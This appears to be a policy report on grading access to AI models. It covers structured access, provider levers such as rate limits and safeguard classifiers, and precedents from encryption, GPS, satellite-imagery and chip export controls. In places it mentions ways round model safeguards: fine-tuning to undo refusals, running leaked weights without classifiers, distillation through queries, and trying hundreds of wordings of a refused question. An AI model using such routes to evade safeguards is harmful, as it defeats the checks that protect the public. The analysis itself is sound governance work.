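# Regulating AI models by degree of access

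## What does it mean to regulate access by degree?

Regulating an AI model by degree of access means setting how much access each user has. More familiar rules cover only whether the model is available at all. A provider can let the public ask a model questions at a modest rate, let a business send thousands of requests a minute, let a vetted security firm work with some protections turned off, and give nobody a copy of the model. The companies that build the models usually choose these limits, but governments also influence them through export law, safety law and occasional direct orders.

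### Weights, tokens and licences

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study it and change it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights online for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers, and users reach the model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. Providers measure use in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens the model returned.

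Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model, for instance to make it better at legal drafting or at a minority language. The same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's traffic and stops the model from answering when a request looks risky. The classifiers on Fable 5 detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Because a classifier is separate from the model's weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier.

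The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from least to most open: (1) no access outside the company, (2) a hosted application, (3) an API, (4) an API that permits fine-tuning, (5) downloadable weights, (6) weights, training code and data with restrictions on use, and (7) the same without restrictions. "Open or closed" describes these choices poorly, since people commonly call all of the first four "closed".

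In export law, a licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. Its *Part 772* distinguishes them from licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export under stated conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as sharing or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and excludes permanent residents from the rule. The bureau's regulation treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Release" covers inspection that reveals the technology, and spoken or written exchanges of it. This definition fits a blueprint or source file, but applies less clearly when a person types a question into a hosted model and never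 sees its weights.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, gave the fullest early account of letting people use a model under conditions. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that a developer can offer a model as a tool while keeping the file, which people could otherwise read and copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens some of a building's doors. At the time, people were debating whether AI labs should publish the code, the weights, a description of the method, or nothing, and he thought that question was too narrow.

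The provider then has two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, governs who may use the system and for what. Some use controls are built into the software and others into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it, cap their queries, sort users into tiers, change the rules later and cut off anyone who breaks them. Shevlane's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI treated some applications as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged a third group case by case (social media posts).

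The other kind of control covers modification and reproduction. Without it, controls on use achieve little, because a user with the weights can retrain the model until it learns what the developer left out, and a user with the training code can run the training again without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. A user with neither can send the model enough queries to train a new one on the answers. Shevlane suggested query quotas partly to limit this, so a rate limit can protect a model's design as well as limit its use.

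The case for regulating access by degree is that both secrecy and publication have drawbacks. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter companion piece, Shevlane writes that secrecy prevents outsiders from studying the model well enough to make it safe and wastes its useful applications. After publishing information, a developer cannot take it back or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

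Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the know-how behind a technology fails to separate good uses from bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT was released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive outputs. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online got full use of the model, and the rest could not produce any text.

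He also raises the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are hard to reverse. A developer that hosts its model can start with limited access, watch the effects, and widen or withdraw access as it learns.

The obvious objection is that this approach gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also argues that handing everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. That seems right, but someone who depends on a provider's permission is still in a weaker position than someone who owns a copy, and in 2022 Shevlane could only sketch the outside framework that would make that permission fair.

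### Access as a field of study

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argued that companies and governments were making access decisions with very little to guide them. They call the missing discipline "model access governance" and break each access decision into three choices: which aspect of the model to offer (weights, code, training data or outputs), which style of access to allow (such as sampling answers, inspecting the internals or fine-tuning), and which group to give it to (such as company staff, auditors, a government institute, researchers or the public).

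Kembery and colleagues argue for a separate field because mistakes in either direction do harm. If a model escapes through one careless release, it is a risk everywhere for as long as copies survive. Too much caution delays safety research, which often needs deeper access than a chat window gives, and leaves decisions about the technology to a small group. They found few measurements of how much risk or benefit any given style of access adds, and doubted that companies would fill the gap unprompted, since responsible choices may conflict with duties to shareholders. They also found no major law that explicitly distinguished between styles of access.

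The paper's most practical recommendation is that evaluators should test the same model under several types of access, checking each time what harm it can do and how easily users can prompt it to bypass its safeguards. The paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but the recommendation is sound because a regulator cannot learn from a chat-window test what the same model would do after fine-tuning.

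### The levers

A provider has at least six settings, or access levers, to work with.

| Lever | What it limits | Who can change the setting | How it moves | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response latency | Time between a request and the answer | The provider | A number | Yes, from the next request |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens in a given time | The provider; customers can ask for more | A number | Yes, from the next request |
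| Safeguard strength | Which requests get an answer from the full model | The provider | Partly a number (how cautious the classifier is), partly steps (which subjects it covers) | Yes, for future requests |
| Release delay | Time between one group's first access and the next group's | The provider, until the next group gets in | A number | Only while the delay is still running |
| Fine-tuning rights | Whether and how a user may retrain the model | The provider, while it hosts the model | Steps: none, approved changes on the provider's servers, free modification | Yes on hosted models; no for anyone who holds the weights |
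| Weight access | Who holds a copy | The developer, before release | Steps: nobody, chosen recipients, everyone | No, once the weights are public |

Rate limits are the most routine of these. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, which are set for each customer organisation according to its usage tier. A customer that already uses half its allowance can ask for more. Customers can also set some controls themselves, within the provider's limits. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, they can set a spending limit below their tier's cap. Similarly, according to an Anthropic help page, a user of Fable can choose whether a blocked request switches to a weaker model or pauses the conversation, but the block remains in place either way.

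Deliberate latency would work like a rate limit, since a provider that runs the model can also hold back the answer.

Anthropic has already adjusted the safeguards on a model in wide use. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that an update had cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. In September, Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same figure for medical and biology questions, along with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic made these changes on its own servers, so users did not have to install a new copy. Anthropic presents the change as a cut in false alarms. The number of interventions alone does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through, so an 85% fall does not mean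 the safeguard is 85% weaker.

The length of a release delay is also a matter of degree, but a developer can adjust it only until the model is released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It put Fable 5 on general release in June, once it judged its new classifiers strong enough. Anthropic could have extended the delay from two months to four. After the June launch, it could still withdraw the model, but the defenders no longer had a head start.

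Weight access differs from the other five levers because publishing the weights disables those levers for everyone who downloads a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that the developer can no longer monitor a copy's use, cap the rate, revoke access or update the safeguards. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere survive. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes an intermediate step, letting only credentialed researchers download frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. Shevlane's worry about recipients who pass things on applies fully to these downloads.

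Latency, rate limits and release delay can vary continuously, and a classifier's strictness more or less can too. Fine-tuning rights come in steps, and publishing the weights is a single, irreversible step. A rule that requires "turning down access" may be impossible to follow if it doesn't specify which of these controls to adjust.

Even when an access setting can be adjusted gradually, its effect may not change gradually. Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum of access" wrongly suggests that what people can do with a model grows in proportion to the access they get. Halving a token allowance might halve the output of an automated hacking campaign, but would make no difference to someone who needs one answer. The settings also affect one another, because users can sometimes use access to one part of a model to extract another. A generous rate limit can let users collect enough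 answers to train another model on them, a process called distillation. Lowering the limit later would not let the provider recall that model.

### What a tier allows, and who gets in

An access tier is a named combination of lever settings for one class of users. Writers often fail to distinguish what a tier includes from who qualifies for it.

In the June 2026 launch, Anthropic separated the question of who could use a model from the question of which safeguards applied. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had all its classifiers on. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. It could admit more defenders without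 changing any safeguards, as it planned to do through a trusted access programme, or restore a safeguard without removing any users.

Deciding whom to admit to an access tier and deciding what the tier allows can go wrong in different ways. If a provider admits the wrong person, that person can use everything in the tier, and the provider can fix the mistake by closing one account. If the tier allows too much, every honest member has a capability that the provider should not have granted, and rechecking their identities will not help. Admission decisions rely on evidence about a person's identity and purpose, while decisions about what the tier allows rely on tests of the model.

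Engineers already build systems with this separation. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and several vendors' models, with separate rules for who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. Except for pilot groups, each layer of access rules can only narrow what the layer above permits, while spending caps follow separate rules. The gateway can use a staff directory, but no provider has an equivalent for the general public.

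Toh and Jain propose that regulators run three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it and on what terms. But who may obtain a system and on what terms are also separate questions, and their tiers answer both at once. Frontier capability is available only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public download. This would be simple to administer, but it leaves no obvious place for an unvetted member of the public to use a frontier model behind heavy safeguards, as Fable 5 allowed.

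The deemed export rule is almost purely a rule about admission. Once a technology is controlled, whether a release counts as a deemed export depends on the recipient's nationality and residence, not on the amount released. A foreign national who reads one controlled page and another who reads a thousand have both received a deemed export.

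## How have earlier laws graded access to dual-use technology?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and governments have graded access to it for decades. Each shipment either needs an export licence or doesn't, but access varies by product and destination through three parts of the regulations. A control list entry describes a kind of product and gives it a code. The US entry 5A002, for example, covers equipment that encrypts data. A technical threshold inside the entry decides which products count. For the most common type of encryption in 5A002, the threshold is a key longer than 56 bits. Licence exceptions then let exporters ship some products above the threshold to some destinations without a licence. A reprint of the regulations by Counsel Stack lists more than a dozen exceptions, including ones for gift parcels, baggage, computers and encryption.

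US export rules for encryption grade access finely, by both destination and product. The main exception to the licence requirement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, excludes two groups of countries that the US embargoes or accuses of supporting terrorism. Under BIS's *License Exception ENC* guidance, exporters of one class of items can ship to a list of favoured countries as soon as they file a classification request, but must wait 30 days before shipping to other eligible countries. For network infrastructure, unpublished source code and products customised for governments, *License Exception ENC* also requires sales reports twice a year. Mass-market products, roughly those that anyone can buy at retail and whose encryption the buyer can't easily change, need no licence outside the excluded countries.

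Published source code gets easier treatment than unpublished code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software* (2016) includes a separate exception for publicly available encryption source code. A company can therefore face lighter rules for publishing its code than for selling it to one foreign customer. This makes some sense, because a licence can do little to control a file that everyone already has.

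### Encryption: from 40 bits to paperwork

In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to give quick approval to mass-market products that used either of two named ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Key length is convenient to regulate because it determines how long an attacker needs to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

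Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to break exportable encryption. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. By then the government had moved export control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. At the end of that year, Commerce dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export keys of any length to non-government users in most countries after a technical review.

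Exporters had also found ways around the limit, which didn't apply to foreign competitors. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. The limit was costing American firms sales while helping intelligence agencies less and less. The 56-bit threshold remains in 5A002, but it now mostly determines who has to file paperwork.

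Loosening the export rules on encryption did not fix the weak products that companies had already shipped under them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using "export-grade" keys from the 1990s, because programmers had never removed the old option.

### GPS: a degraded signal and a locked receiver

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to give itself a more accurate service than everybody else. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added deliberate errors to the timing and orbit data in the civilian signal, which left civilian positions accurate to about 100 metres. The Defense Department could change the size of the error from the ground without modifying any receivers. It switched the error off for a time around the 1991 Gulf War because it was short of military receivers and its troops were using civilian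 ones.

Civilian users could cancel most of the error in their GPS positions. A receiver at a precisely known location can compare its GPS position with its true one and broadcast the difference to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard funded and ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had added.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, saying that civilian users would get positions up to ten times more accurate. By then the government had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region, which protected troops without degrading the service worldwide. In 2007 it announced that the next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

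The limits on receivers lasted longer. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, governments controlled receivers that worked at speeds above 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) and altitudes above 18 kilometres. Manufacturers programmed ordinary receivers to stop giving positions beyond those limits. Some receivers stopped when they passed either limit rather than both, so they failed on slow research balloons at high altitude. The governments later dropped the altitude limit and raised the speed limit to 600 metres per second.

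A skilled hobbyist can build a receiver without the lock. But the rule inconveniences few people, because hardly anyone except missile and satellite builders needs to navigate at that speed. A numerical limit rarely separates the dangerous use of a technology from nearly all its other uses, as this one does.

### Satellite images: resolution, delay and availability

Commercial satellite imagery is the closest of the four precedents to a hosted AI model, since the operator keeps the satellite and sells only the images. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, licenses private imaging satellites under a 1992 law. For years its licences capped resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. According to GeoEye's *Private Remote Sensing System License Summary* (2006), images the company collected for commercial sale could be no sharper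 than 0.5 metres in black and white and 2.0 metres in colour.

GeoEye's next satellite could capture finer detail than that, at a resolution of 41 centimetres. SpaceNews reported in late 2007 that the company planned to send the sharpest images only to the US government and to degrade everyone else's on the ground. Some allied governments would receive data directly, through equipment that degraded it automatically.

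Regulators also restricted access by delaying it. Cole (2001), in *Space*, described a licence that required a 24-hour delay between taking a 0.5-metre image and delivering it, so that nobody could use it to target US forces in near real time. By 2007 the delay applied to images sharper than 0.82 metres, and the government dropped it in June of that year. In 2014 the government lowered the resolution limit to 0.25 metres for the imaging company DigitalGlobe. *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* reported that the company still had to wait until a new satellite had been operating for six months before selling its 0.31-metre images commercially.

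Foreign competition made US caps on satellite image resolution harder to defend. In the preamble to *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), NOAA estimated that more than 250 non-US systems had begun operating or been planned since 2006. It barred American radar satellites from imaging more finely than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold data at 0.24 metres. NOAA conceded that its restrictions might have encouraged this competition, because some operators had set up abroad to avoid them.

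The Commerce Department first proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies replied that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule, which eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) reproduces as 15 CFR Part 960, instead sorts satellites by whether customers can already get comparable data elsewhere.

| Tier | Who already offers comparable data | Main conditions |
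|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | A short standard list |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | The standard list, plus obeying temporary orders to limit collection or distribution ("shutter control") and getting the owner's consent before taking detailed images of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones written for that system |

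Data is comparable if it could substitute for the system's data in the market, judged by resolution, colour bands, how often the satellite can image the same place and several other factors. Commerce consults the Defense and State Departments, which can appeal its decision. Commerce can later move a system to a less restrictive tier when competitors catch up, but can move it to a more restrictive one only if the company asks to change its licence. The custom conditions in Tier 3 last one year and can be extended to three. After that, the Secretary of Defense or State must request any extension.

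In July 2023 the first set of custom conditions reached the three-year limit, and NOAA removed 39 of them, including all the temporary ones on one important type of radar. A few stayed at the Defense Secretary's request, subject to yearly renewal, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. This is good evidence that an expiry date can work. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the conditions were worth having, because the office published no detailed list of those it rescinded (Breaking Defense, 2023).

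One older limit applies in every tier. A 1996 law lets US companies distribute satellite images of Israel only at a level of detail available from commercial sources, and it leaves the Department of Commerce to set the exact figure. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), the department found 0.4-metre images readily on sale from several non-US sources and changed the limit from 2.0 metres to 0.4.

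Under the availability test, a system's tier reflects how much good a restriction could do, rather than how dangerous the system is. A system that could help an attacker gets the lightest conditions once a foreign company sells an equivalent, because NOAA reasons that strict conditions on the American company would no longer prevent the harm. For a regulator, the effect of a restriction is arguably more useful to know than the danger of the system.

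The 2026 war with Iran challenged that reasoning. On 6 March, Planet Labs, a US company with more than two hundred imaging satellites, began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran. On 4 April it made the hold indefinite, after the government asked all imagery providers to do so voluntarily (CJR, *Blind Spots*, 2026). The government did not use its shutter-control power, which it had never formally used. Vantor, a competitor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own controls on who could order or buy images (Shakil, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, 2026).

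Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold did. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' images. Iran had its own satellite data, which reporters also used. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* located 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media, checked 109 of them against pictures from a European public satellite programme, and documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites.

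SatNews (2026) reported in July that Planet had lifted its restrictions. Either they had been only partly lifted or they soon returned. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described limits covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported government requests to the companies. Abdel-Ghani also notes that these companies rely heavily on government contracts. The 2020 rule had limited formal orders, but the government got around those limits by making requests as a major customer.

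### AI chips: designing to the number

Controls on computing power used numerical thresholds long before modern AI. The US raised its licensing threshold for computers exported to countries such as China and Russia from 2,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002, as ordinary machines exceeded the earlier limits.

In October 2022 BIS created entry 3A090, which required a licence to export an advanced chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processed. The second was a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, made by the US company Nvidia, met both. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, for a score of 4,992, and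 its connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

A year later BIS dropped the connection test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer kept it outside the controls. BIS kept the 4,800 threshold and added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't get the same power from many smaller chips. It put weaker chips in a lower band, starting at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser designs. For some of these, and for powerful gaming chips, a licence exception let exporters notify BIS and wait for its answer instead of applying for a licence.

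Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, for a score of 2,368. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rules would have covered a chip with that score. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the standard version of the H100, a far more powerful chip. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is generating answers, so the threshold, which measured what mattered for training models, missed much of what mattered for running them.

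BIS closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. By the summer the government had agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 BIS went further and began considering licences for China case by case for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits leave room for Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800. Supporters of tight limits want to slow China's AI development, while supporters of sales want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American hardware. The technical numbers can't settle that argument, which is partly why they have moved in both directions. (The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, came and went in the first half of 2025.)

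A company that designs a weaker product to stay under a published limit, as with the A800 and H20, is complying with the limit, not simply evading it. But the limit works poorly if the company can comply by giving up a feature that matters little to the customer, or if the regulator has left out a feature that matters a lot.

### Where the analogy holds

Earlier laws graded access to services as well as objects. Chips and encryption software are objects that leave the seller's hands, much like downloadable weights. GPS signals and satellite images come from services that an operator keeps running. GeoEye served two grades of customer from the same satellite, and the US could remove the GPS error for the whole world in one night. The usual objection to borrowing from these laws is therefore only half right. It holds that they graded a measurable property of an object, whereas a model's danger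 depends on who is using it and for what.

The strength of encryption in a single copy of a program sometimes depended on whom the user connected to. In the late 1990s, exported web browsers used 40-bit keys with most websites but switched to 128-bit keys with approved banks. Satellite rules also depended on what was being photographed, since the Israel limit and the wartime holds applied to particular places.

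A satellite company can easily check whether a picture shows a restricted place, because it knows the coordinates of every picture it takes. A model provider has to infer the purpose of a question from its wording, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may use the same words. The earlier laws also distinguished fairly few kinds of user (a bank, a foreign ministry, the US government), and most could prove who they were.

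The technical threshold is the part of these laws that transfers worst to AI models. Images can be ranked by resolution because a sharper image shows everything a blurrier one does and more. Models can't be ranked this way, because one model can be better than another at chemistry but worse at hacking. A score for the underlying model also can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. A regulator who wanted to treat them differently would have to grade the model together with its settings and users, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changed either.

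The availability test avoids some of this because it only requires comparing a model with what people can already get. It would still have to be applied task by task. A freely downloadable model might match a restricted one at writing software but fall well short in virology, so the same restriction could be pointless for software and useful for virology. The comparison would also have to include safeguards, since a weaker model without them may give more dangerous help than a stronger one that refuses.

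## What can limits on speed and volume achieve?

Volume is tempting to regulate because a model's use is much easier to measure than its danger. Providers already meter every request to a hosted model because they bill by the token, and they can use the same meter to cap each customer's use. A cap's effect depends on how much use a given harm requires and how many accounts one person can open.

### How providers enforce a cap

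A program that calls a model through an API sends a key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The provider's servers look up the customer's account and check how much of its allowance remains. They then either pass the request to the model or return an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait.

It matters a lot whether a cap applies to a key, a project or a whole organisation. A law that capped use per key would do very little, since one customer can hold many keys. Anthropic sets its limits for the organisation, so a customer gains nothing by creating more keys. The customer can divide the allowance among "workspaces", Anthropic's name for projects. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* gives the example of a workspace held to 1,000 requests a minute inside an organisation allowed 4,000. If the workspace limits add up to more than the organisation's, the organisation's limit still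 applies. OpenAI also sets limits by organisation and by project, and counts both requests and tokens per minute and per day.

Anthropic limits usage with a method called a token bucket (the name is unrelated to tokens of text). Each customer has an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum, and each request draws it down. A customer who has been idle can send a short burst, but total use over a longer period can't exceed the amount refilled in that time plus one full allowance. Anthropic also rejects some requests when a customer's traffic rises sharply, even if it is still under the published cap.

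### From a cap to a total

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) recorded the limits that four providers had published on 22 May 2026. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, or at most 72,000 a day, and its Tier 4 allowed 4,000 a minute, or at most 5.76 million a day. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, a customer reached Tier 4 after buying only $400 of credit in total.

The general bound is simple:

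**total requests ≤ rate × time × number of accounts**

Ten accounts limited to 50 requests a minute each can send at most 5.04 million requests in a week. If the accounts have different limits, the maximum is the sum of those limits multiplied by the time. A rate limit restricts only how fast each account can send requests, so the provider has to control the number of accounts by other means, chiefly identity checks.

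"Accounts" here means separate allowances, and one customer can have several. Anthropic counts batch jobs, which it processes when it has capacity, separately from ordinary requests. A customer on Anthropic's lowest published tier can have 200,000 batch requests waiting in addition to its ordinary requests. The faster service Anthropic sells for some models also has its own limits. Customers can also reach the same models through cloud companies.

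Requests per minute may also be the loosest of the limits that apply. By late 2026 Anthropic had replaced its May tiers, and the new lowest published tier, Start, allowed 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5 but only 100,000 output tokens a minute, or 25 tokens per answer at the full request rate. A customer who wants answers of 1,000 tokens can therefore get only 100 a minute. The tier also capped spending at $500 a month, which covers 10,000 such answers at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, before counting the cost of the input. At 100 answers a minute, the customer would reach that cap within 100 minutes.

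The same tier allows 5.76 million requests a day by one measure and 10,000 useful answers a month by another. A regulator who capped requests per minute would be tightening the limit that matters least. Token caps can understate how much a customer can send, because Anthropic doesn't count input that it has recently processed and stored. A customer with a cap of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them are repeats.

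The change of tiers shows the risk of basing a rule on a provider's own categories. Between May and late 2026, the lowest published cap for Anthropic's newest models rose 80-fold, from 50 requests a minute to 4,000. Some new customers start in an Evaluation tier with lower, unpublished limits, which Anthropic raises automatically as they build up a record. A law that confined unvetted users to "the lowest tier" would have loosened by the same factor without anyone amending it.

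### Which harms need volume

Rearranging the bound gives the number of accounts a harmful project needs, which is the number of requests it requires divided by the number one account can send in the time available. The table applies the May 2026 caps to five uses. The quantities are illustrative, and the calculation ignores token and spending limits.

| Use | Requests | One account at 50 a minute | One account at 4,000 a minute |
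|---|---|---|---|
| Get one dangerous answer | 1 | At once | At once |
| Try 500 wordings of a refused question | 500 | 10 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Examine a million websites for flaws, one request each | 1 million | 14 days | 4 hours |
| Do a day's work with 1,000 agents, each sending two requests a minute | 2.88 million | 40 days | 12 hours |
| Collect answers to train another model | 10 million | 139 days | 42 hours |

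A cap of 50 a minute greatly slows the last three uses if the user has only one account, while a cap of 4,000 hardly slows any of them. Running the 1,000 agents would take 40 accounts at the lower cap and half of one account's allowance at the higher cap.

No workable cap on requests can stop someone who needs only one good answer. If a model will explain a missing step in making a pathogen, the cap would have to be zero. Even someone who has to search for a wording that gets past a safeguard can find one in minutes at 50 requests a minute. A provider can hinder that search more by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier than by limiting how fast they send requests.

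Some large-scale harms require little use of a model. An attacker who wants to scan a million websites can ask a model to write a scanning program, then run the program without the model. A cap on volume restrains this attacker only if each website requires fresh work from the model, such as reading unfamiliar code and adapting an attack to it. Highly automated hacking may require fresh work for each target, but spam that varies one template does not.

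A single request can also do more than before. Ansari points out that developers now get more capability from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or running it as an agent with tools. One request may therefore start hours of work. A cap on tokens or computing time would limit this better than a cap on requests, but it would become less effective over time as more efficient models do more with each token.

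### Slowing the answer

A provider could also deliberately increase latency (the wait for an answer), either for everyone or only for requests that look risky. This would have different effects from a rate limit.

The best reason to slow a model's responses is to finish checking an answer before the user sees it. Chat applications usually display text as the model produces it. If a classifier detects a problem in the fifth paragraph, the provider can cut the answer off, but the user has already read the first four. Holding the whole answer until the check is complete would fix this, but would delay the answer by a few seconds or perhaps a minute.

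Human review needs much longer delays and can cover only a tiny share of traffic. If a provider sent reviewers one in every thousand requests from a single customer using the full Tier 4 allowance, they would have 5,760 requests to review each day. At two minutes per request, that would take 24 people working eight-hour shifts. Human review is feasible only for the few requests that a classifier has picked out, so its quality depends on the classifier.

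A delay also slows agents, because an agent often needs one answer before it can ask the next question. A job with 200 steps of 10 seconds each takes about 33 minutes, and an extra 30 seconds per step stretches it to two hours and 13 minutes. That gives people watching the agent more time to notice a problem and stop it. But the delay doesn't limit how many agents run at once, so someone with 100 agents could run 400 and get as much done per hour as before. To reduce the total, the provider would also have to cap simultaneous requests.

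How much a delay would affect ordinary users depends on what they are doing. A 30-second delay would take 20 minutes a day from somebody who sends 40 chat messages, and would make spoken conversation impossible. A company that processes documents overnight would barely notice. A patient attacker would barely notice either, while a security team responding to a break-in would suffer more than almost anyone. This is a strong argument for short holds on particular kinds of request rather than a general delay.

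The US stock exchange IEX shows how a short delay can be useful. It passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX uses that time to update the prices of certain orders before very fast traders can exploit out-of-date ones. The delay works because IEX does something specific during it, and it lasts no longer than that task requires. An AI provider that delayed answers without checking anything would gain much less.

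Providers already sell access at different speeds. OpenAI offers a priority service at a higher price, a cheaper "flex" service that may reject requests when it is busy, and a batch service that can take up to 24 hours. Anthropic sells a fast mode. It would therefore be technically easy to limit some users, or requests on some subjects, to the slow service.

There is no such rule in the regimes Ansari surveyed, which are the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold, a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, and the UK's emerging code of practice. According to Ansari, none of their thresholds imposes any duty on inference (running a trained model to produce answers). The study's twenty control mechanisms don't include a deliberate delay either, though someone may have proposed one elsewhere.

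### What "deployable" means

Ansari's study is the most systematic assessment of rate limiting as a regulatory tool in this literature. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including usage meters, output filters, cryptographic proofs and emergency shutdowns. These came from a list of 27 candidates, narrowed to those that were distinct from one another and supported by both academic work and evidence about commercial products. The product evidence came from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, with a lighter survey of Amazon's Bedrock.

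Each mechanism gets one of four readiness ratings:

- *Currently deployable*: the basic technology is in commercial use at a major provider.
- *Near-term*: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion.
- *Requires R&D*: key parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- *Speculative*: nobody has put it into production.

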